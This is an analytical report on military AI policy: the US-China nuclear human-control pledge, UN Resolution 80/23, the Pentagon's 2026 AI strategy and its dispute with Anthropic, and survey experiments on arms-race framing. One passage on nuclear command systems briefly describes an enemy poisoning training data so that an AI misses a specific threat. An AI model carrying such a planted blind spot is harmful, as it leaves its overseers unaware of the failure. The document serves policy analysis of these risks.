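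The American accusation that rivals are irresponsible is well supported against Russia, though more by its general conduct in war than by its use of AI. China's complaint that the United States seeks military dominance is also well supported, since American leaders have stated that goal. China's complaint about weak oversight of AI companies is harder to assess and has little bearing on how the armed forces use what they buy. The American accusation against China has the least evidence behind it. Chinese forces have not fought a war since 1979, so nobody outside China, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how carefully they would use AI in one.

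## Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one limit on military AI. At a summit in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The other recognised nuclear powers have made similar statements. However, no nuclear-armed state voted for a similar demand by the UN General Assembly a year later.

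### The Biden-Xi statement

The statement is a very loose political commitment. It is one sentence in a meeting summary that does not define "human control", provide a way to check the commitment or set a date for further talks. Biden was also about to leave office, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) points out. Still, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

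The United States had been asking for the pledge. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States, Britain and France had already made such a commitment and would welcome one from China and Russia. He called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". Unusually, "responsible" referred to something fairly definite, and the United States invited its rivals to meet the standard instead of assuming they would fall short. China also got some of its own language. According to the summary, both leaders want to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase Chinese diplomats favour.

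### Who has promised what

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects governments' pledges. The main ones follow.

| Government | Date | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
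| United States and China | November 2024 | human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| United States | May 2026 | a human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

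Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

The August 2022 wording is the broadest. Its promise about actions critical to "informing" the president's decision whether to launch ought to cover the satellite warnings, intelligence and military advice the president relies on. The Biden-Xi sentence covers only the decision. In its defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress focused on the step after the decision, saying that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's orders. The REAIM text agreed in Seoul in September 2024 repeated the broad wording, but the 2026 text left it out. China did not endorse the Seoul text, though it accepted the narrower Biden-Xi wording two months later.

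Russia has not joined a shared statement like the one Biden and Xi made. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said it already ensures human judgement, under strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders. A "decisive role" for people is compatible with a large role for machines. Still, Russia's wording on nuclear weapons is notably close to the Western position, given that it rejects most Western language about human control of AI weapons.

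The United States also kept its pledge after a change of president. The Trump administration let the 2023 declaration on responsible military AI lapse and refused to endorse the latest REAIM text, yet in May 2026 it restated the nuclear commitment in full. It objects to international rules but evidently accepts that a person should decide whether to start a nuclear war.

Washington and Beijing have kept the principle but done little to develop it. China's white paper of November 2025 says that humans should bear ultimate responsibility and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control, which is broader but vaguer than the 2024 sentence. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. Kimball (2026), of the association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration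 had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear matters since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to open talks on AI in nuclear systems at their September summit in Washington. The two presidents reportedly discussed human control in November, but in relation to autonomous weapons.

### Why this limit is easier to accept

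A simple calculation shows why rivals can agree on this limit when they agree on few others. Suppose that a country would gain *b* each year by letting a machine decide when to launch, mainly because retaliation would be faster and more certain. Suppose also that the machine has a probability *q* of launching by mistake in any year, and that each side would lose *L* in the resulting war. Automation is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *qL*. If *L* is a thousand times *b*, automation is a mistake once the yearly chance of a false launch exceeds one in a thousand.

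The rival's choice hardly affects this comparison. If the rival automates its launches, it creates a second danger, and copying it would only add to that danger. In the assurance game, a state had to be two-thirds sure that the other side would hold back before it did so itself. Here it can hold back without that confidence, so it does not need foreign inspectors, whom no government will let examine its nuclear command.

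Zero-sum thinking can still undermine this result. Suppose our automation reduces the rival's security by as much as it increases ours, and we again subtract a fraction *w* of the rival's payoff from our own. Automation is then worthwhile if *b*(1 + *w*) is greater than *qL*(1 − *w*). If *w* is one half, we would accept a yearly risk of up to three in a thousand instead of one in a thousand. If *w* is 1, we would accept any risk. Governments that talk about racing for dominance have nevertheless promised not to automate, so they probably do not see nuclear war in purely zero-sum terms.

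The argument depends on *b* being small, as it is for a country with missile submarines at sea, which can retaliate hours or days after an attack. *b* is larger for a country that fears one strike could kill its leaders and destroy most of its weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that situation, but by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, although this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine. A government in that position would give up much more by making the pledge than Washington or Beijing does.

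Sullivan said that neither country had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Arpu's *AI Out of Nuclear Launch Decisions, Say US and China*. As with China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, their promise to keep AI out of launch decisions is therefore weak evidence that either country would keep a promise that required it to give up more.

### What a human decision leaves open

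In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve far more, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the sensors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If a program had done his job and passed the alarm up as genuine, a person would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would have satisfied the Biden-Xi statement.

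Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers everything from watching for an attack to planning a response and sending the order. Mennesson and Harjani explain in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that AI is risky in these systems partly because there is little data for training a program to recognise a nuclear attack, and there are few benchmarks for judging its performance. A program that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the program fails to detect a particular threat, and the owner might not find out until that threat appeared. Armed forces also keep these systems isolated and secret, which makes it hard to verify that the AI in them is sound.

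Another danger, Mennesson and Harjani warn, is automation bias, especially in operators under pressure. The speed of AI can also leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy if commanders feel obliged to keep up. Kimball adds that a program might give commanders a list of options that omits the more creative ones. If the list contains only three possible strikes, for example, a president still makes the final choice, but the program has already excluded the option of calling the other side.

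Kimball also fears that autonomous weapons could attack a country's nuclear infrastructure and provoke it to retaliate. No rule about the victim's launch procedures would prevent that. He cites an Indian attack during the 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details about AI's role in it.

AI could reduce some of these dangers. A program that compared satellite data with radar might have caught the 1983 error sooner than Petrov did, and with less reliance on one man's judgement. Switzerland told the General Assembly's First Committee that AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A ban on all AI in nuclear command would therefore sacrifice some safety benefits as well as military power.

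The next agreement will be harder to reach than the first, because better warning and faster planning are very useful to an armed force, and their danger is less obvious than that of a machine that can launch weapons on its own authority. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". If a rival's software shortens the time a country's leaders have to respond, they will be tempted to rely more on software themselves. Each side's restraint then depends on what the other does, as in the assurance game, and neither can check what the other is doing.

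Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers discuss automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and that their officials report regularly on how they use AI and submit to independent audits. The audits seem the least likely, given the secrecy. His suggestion that states give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation looks more useful, because leaders would not have to answer a warning within minutes and could check whether it was true. A country confident that its weapons would survive an attack could adopt that policy alone, whatever its rivals did with AI.

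### Resolution 80/23

Mexico brought a resolution on the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges the nuclear powers to publish policies saying that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they carry them out. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The resolution is not binding, and it asks states to share information only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate stressed that the resolution created no new body and cost nothing.

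The First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, explaining the vote for itself, Britain and the United States, said the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). This is partly fair, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason for voting no, because other countries had the same complaint and voted differently. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. Switzerland thought the text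 should have said more about how AI could prevent nuclear war, and voted in favour.

According to RSIS, Russia argued that the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Those powers know the most about their own command systems and would have to make any changes to them. But as of July 2026 they were not holding such discussions, so waiting for them would postpone the UN debate indefinitely.

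Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too little, because AI creates nuclear dangers outside command systems too. Pakistan also said it overlooked differences in how the nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose about them. RSIS says only that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers.

None of these governments objected to human control itself. France, Britain and the United States restated their own pledge immediately after criticising the resolution, and that pledge is about as broad as the Assembly's demand. China could more plausibly say that the demand went further than anything it had accepted, since the resolution called for oversight of a whole command system and China had agreed only to human control of one decision. The United States voted against the resolution and China declined to support it, although the text cites the Biden-Xi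 statement with approval.

Concern about outside scrutiny is a better explanation, although only Pakistan came close to giving it. A government can decide what its own pledge means, but if it accepts the Assembly's version, other countries can ask each year what it has done to comply. RSIS thinks the nuclear powers wanted to avoid such expectations, even from a nonbinding text, and notes that they have always been reluctant to reveal anything about these systems. Some of that reluctance is sensible, because details of how a country would order a launch could help an enemy prevent it. But a published policy need not contain such details, and the resolution allowed for secrecy.

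Scrutiny and forum are hard to separate, because a General Assembly debate is a form of scrutiny by countries without nuclear weapons. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text to reach agreement and that the nuclear powers had still rejected it. If the nuclear powers had objected mainly to the wording, those concessions should have won over at least one of them.

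Rivalry between the nuclear powers explains less. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists it among the limits on the resolution, along with uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Rivalry may well prevent the talks that would have to follow. But the United States voted with Russia and North Korea, and none of these governments cited the risk that a rival would cheat or get ahead as a reason.

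The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. In early December of that year, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control over the weapons at a conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.

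## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

A government can limit its own military AI without a treaty, by setting rules for testing and approval or by accepting a supplier's conditions. These limits don't depend on rivals' compliance, so the risk that China or Russia would cheat is no reason to reject them. But a government might still reject them for fear of falling behind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, used that fear to justify removing what he called "blockers" to military AI. Weeks later the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, drop two restrictions on how the military could use them. The perceived race explains most of Hegseth's decision but little of the demand to Anthropic.

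### A race that needs no gap

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January, committing the Department of War (2026) to becoming an "AI-first" force and securing "Military AI Dominance". One of the strategy's seven lead projects would have AI agents help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wants the department to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

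He calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and says that the United States is ahead, but he refers to "adversaries" without naming China or Russia or describing any foreign weapon or programme. At the launch in Texas, he said that the country had to dominate military AI so that no adversary could exploit it, according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

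Believers in the missile gap thought the Soviet Union was ahead, whereas Hegseth argues that the United States leads and must move quickly to stay ahead. The argument for haste therefore works whether a country is trying to catch up or to keep its lead. Better intelligence ended the belief in a missile gap, but it could hardly refute a claim that doesn't depend on what the rival has.

Hegseth claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, though he may also have meant agreement between Pentagon offices.) This may be true of a particular system, but adopting it as a general rule means deciding that a system's risks are acceptable before testing it. It also means treating a program that picks targets like one that sorts maintenance records. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation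 and certification" among the blockers, alongside slow hiring and contracting. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The strategy also redefines "responsible AI". Earlier American texts stressed testing and human responsibility. Hegseth instead attacks "ideological 'tuning'" of models and tells the Pentagon to use models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

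### Which safeguards changed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The United States describes its purpose as reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

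On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also cancels President Biden's main memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance issued under it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

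That criticism is a little harsh, since Trump also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", orders common testing methods, and keeps commanders accountable for what the AI does. One expert told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive. How much changes depends largely on the new text. Its 3 September deadline apparently passed without a public announcement, so the 2023 rules for autonomous weapons may still be in force.

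The confirmed changes are therefore to the rules around the directive. Suppliers have to accept any lawful use, a Pentagon board can waive the department's internal requirements, the Biden memorandum is no longer in effect, and any American work on the 2023 Political Declaration has ended. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing requirements are much less effective if few people are left to run the tests.

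Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the rushed timetable on military grounds, arguing in effect that weak safeguards would help a rival. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an accident could lead a host country to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, and that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

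The Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar view in June. Its draft defence bill would write the directive's requirement for human judgment and its review process into law, which would prevent a secretary from rewriting them and the new board from waiving them. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, which would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the text came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so senators of both parties evidently thought the country could compete under such rules.

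Hegseth is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping cheap drones than the drones cost. That would be a good reason to buy the drones even without a race. The officials in charge want Congress to grant the command special powers, but they wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't.

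### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late February that it had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). The Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis and other work. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates below come mostly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

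| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump says the company's "selfishness" is endangering American troops |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
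| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

Amodei supported the restriction on fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI models were too unreliable to run them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and he thought AI could make it possible in ways the law had not foreseen.

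Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. The Pentagon still would not write the exceptions into the contract. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said the Pentagon's position had not meaningfully changed during the talks. The two sides were fighting over uses that the Pentagon said it did not want, which suggests that the real issue was who would decide which uses were allowed.

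The dispute was harder to settle because some existing air-defence systems meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so a company that refuses "fully" autonomous weapons has to say where full autonomy begins. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Pentagon directive's definitions need only an update.

OpenAI, a competitor, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline and accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract also reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. The two companies had similar worries, but OpenAI relied more on existing law and Pentagon policy to address them, while Anthropic wanted its own restrictions.

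### The legal measures

According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a military that depends heavily on a product has more to fear from a supplier who might withhold it. But if that was the Pentagon's worry, the label was a strange way to address it, since it deprived the Pentagon of Claude altogether.

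The Pentagon used only the label. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic said that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and that the company would go to court. The September ruling, by the appeals court in Washington, concerned the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In a separate case in March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked a separate designation under another law, along with Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products.

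The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk of the kind the law covers. This finding concerns the Pentagon's legal powers and doesn't settle whether Anthropic's restrictions were sensible. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA, an industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain about what might count as one. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

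The government has since applied its position to all companies through NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier could not withdraw a model on its own, even if it had safety concerns.

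### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can refuse to fund it, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A supplier's restriction could also hamper a crew under attack. If fifty drones were approaching a ship and a contract clause kept its software from firing without a person's approval for each shot, the officers on board would have good reason to resent the clause.

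A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. A company that makes car brakes may refuse to sell them for aircraft without taking control of aviation policy. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly of this kind. His objection to mass surveillance instead concerns what the government should do with a product that works. The case for leaving that choice to elected officials is stronger in principle, although citizens also have the most reason to want an outside check when the government is watching them.

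These principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. A government's right to decide how it fights doesn't entitle it to every company's help. It can buy from another company, as the Pentagon did, and needs no special justification to do so. Excluding a company from other firms' Pentagon work requires evidence of a security risk, and forcing it to remove safeguards would require a much better reason than inconvenience. The democratic argument is also weaker when the rules are internal ones that the Pentagon can waive without asking Congress.

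### How much China had to do with it

Both sides mentioned foreign rivals, but their agreement about the competition did not help resolve the dispute. Amodei supplied the Pentagon because he wanted to use AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and Hegseth's demand came from a strategy that presents everything as part of a race. The reasons specific to the dispute were about who controls a weapon and whether a supplier can be trusted to keep it running.

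The AI race with China probably affected the speed of the dispute more than its substance, because officials who want every new model in use within 30 days have little patience for negotiating exceptions. Even if China had no military AI, the Pentagon would still not want a company to be able to switch off its software during a war, and Anthropic would still doubt that its models could safely choose targets.

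NSPM-11 relies more heavily on comparisons with rivals. Trump complains in it that earlier administrations slowed the military with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and he calls the American military the "most effective and moral" in history. He states the competitors' carelessness as fact, without offering evidence. In 2021 the national commission on AI had said only that it saw little evidence of rigorous procedures in rival countries.

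His conclusion also fits the contrast badly, because if oversight makes American AI better than a rival's, the country loses some of that advantage by weakening it. Trump would answer that the rules he is removing were mere bureaucracy and that the real safeguards remain, but nobody can assess that claim until the new directive is public.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not prove that anyone was careless, because teams can review targets in parallel and may have approved many of them before the war. But at that rate, "a human decides" could describe anything from a long investigation to a brief look at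 a screen.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The causes are disputed. Newsweek cites press reports, sourced to American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that a human made the final decision about targets, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

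If outdated intelligence was the cause, the mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts misidentified the building and relied on old maps. But software can make such an error more dangerous by turning old records into strikes faster than people can check them, and an operator with automation bias may be less likely to question the software's output. Without the findings, it is impossible to say which of these happened in Minab.

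The strike therefore cannot show that American military AI is irresponsible, and it certainly cannot support the claim that American military AI sets a standard for others. That claim depends on how a military responds when something goes wrong as well as on its rules beforehand. Records of how the software and its operators selected the target, like those the Senate committee wants kept for autonomous weapons, might answer the main question. Amodei's uncertainty also matters, because a supplier that cannot find out how its customer used a model cannot learn from the model's mistakes, whatever its contract forbids.

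### Does speed without safeguards bring security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that countries make themselves less safe when they remove rules on AI to win a race. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Hegseth's later sentence about imperfect alignment is very close to that definition.

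Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but rejects three assumptions behind deregulating to win. The first is that the lead would last. He argues that a brief advantage would not justify a permanent loss of safeguards, and notes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules substantially slow innovation. He responds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that moving faster without rules would make the country safer overall. He argues that deregulation would help adversaries spread disinformation, make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually leave countries with AI systems they could not control.

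His point about short-lived leads supports his case less than he thinks. If a rival is only a few months behind, a rule that delays development by a few months could put the rival ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a narrow lead gave the leader a stronger incentive to skimp on safety. His figures date from 2025 and compare models in tests, which is weak evidence of how well an army uses them. Most of the dangers he describes come from AI in general, so relaxing a rule for testing drones, for example, would not make biological weapons easier to build.

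Abiri's doubts about the burden of rules apply better to the military. Some safeguards slow an army down, but many also prevent it from fielding weapons that fail. He also thinks the policy survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. This explanation only partly fits the Pentagon case, since Anthropic asked for more restrictions than its customer would accept.

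The serious reply to Abiri is that a real lag could lead to deaths. Suppose a new defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month in wartime, and six months of tests would have a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people. During a war, the delay would lead to 60 deaths and the tests would prevent 40 on average, so the army should field the system at once. In peacetime, with a 10 percent chance that a war will be under way during those months, the delay would lead to only six deaths on average, and the tests are clearly worthwhile.

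The numbers are invented, but they show why Hegseth's instruction to approach risks "as if we were at war" matters. Officials who follow it would use the wartime calculation even in peacetime. Hegseth could fairly answer that the United States was at war seven weeks later. But officials would still have to do the calculation for each system, because a fault that might kill 400 people would justify the tests in wartime too.

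Trump has been less absolute than his secretary of war. In early November he said of AI in general, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Still, his condition allows the United States to lose a little ground for the sake of safety, which a government that thought in purely zero-sum terms could not accept. Rules on testing or incident reports would probably meet it. But he did not say how far behind would be too far. Estimates of who is ahead depend heavily on what is measured, so an official who disliked a guardrail could usually find a measure on which China was catching up.

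## Survey experiments on fear of falling behind

When the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it had a new president, was growing more hostile to the UN and often described AI as a race. Any of these could have influenced the vote, and nobody can repeat it without the talk of a race to see whether the result changes. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. The groups should then be similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the message.

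Experiments so far suggest that Americans become more willing to build AI weapons when they learn that other countries are building them. Urging them to win a race with China seems to add little. Framing means describing the same facts in a different way. The first result is not really about framing, because it comes from telling people a new fact. Far fewer experiments have tested framing.

### Horowitz's experiment on autonomous weapons

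Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, wanted to know how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban had cited the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". A 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, had found that most Americans disliked the idea of such weapons.

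In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked one group about autonomous weapons without giving any context, and 48 percent opposed them, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. Support rose significantly among those who read about foreign development. In a later lecture, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms disappeared "all of a sudden" once they heard that adversaries already had such programmes.

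That overstates what a change in average support can show, since some people will have kept their qualms. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), he took comfort that his first group answered much as Carpenter's respondents had. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but two samples can start from the same opinion and still react differently to a message.

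Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. None of his respondents read about a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that he did this deliberately because Carpenter had already shown public opposition, and he wanted to see how easily it would weaken. He agreed that bad news about the weapons would probably increase opposition.

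Carpenter was mainly defending the idea of a public conscience, and she is right that people's reactions to favourable assumptions don't measure it. Her objection also matters for the fear of falling behind. If a story about dead civilians moves opinion as much as news of a rival's programme does, that fear is just one persuasive argument among several. Horowitz didn't test the other arguments, so we can't tell from his experiment whether this is the case.

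### Three messages about a race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to testing the framing itself in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. GovAI describes the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* and gives the wording in *Appendix B*. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, while the others read one of three further messages.

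- **Nationalist:** Military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that American AI stays ahead of China's. A leaked memo by a White House security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- **War risk:** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or cannot control, which could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
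- **Common humanity:** The same warning about a rush to deploy, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers can also use it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

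| Message | People | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7 | 51.2 |

Support for military AI was slightly lower among people given the nationalist message than in the control group, but chance could easily explain the difference. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly plus or minus six percentage points. The message could have raised support by four or five points without the experiment detecting it, but a rise of ten points is very unlikely.

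Only the war-risk message had a detectable effect. GovAI reports that it lowered agreement with the investment statement "by 27%", but the share of people who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent. The 27 percent is probably a proportional fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Calculated from the published answers, excluding people who said they didn't know, that average falls from about 0.62 to 0.43. The true fall could plausibly be anything from 0.04 to 0.35. The wording in GovAI's *Executive summary*, that the message "slightly decreases" support, describes the effect better.

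Even this small effect may be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements gives six comparisons, and if none of the messages had worked, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The common-humanity message also contained the same warning, word for word, but had no detectable effect. So either Musk's line about a world war worried people, or the result was luck.

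None of the messages detectably changed support for cooperation with China. Support was two or three points higher with the two warnings and lower by about the same amount with the nationalist message. We would expect this pattern if the messages had small effects, but all of the differences are within the margin of error.

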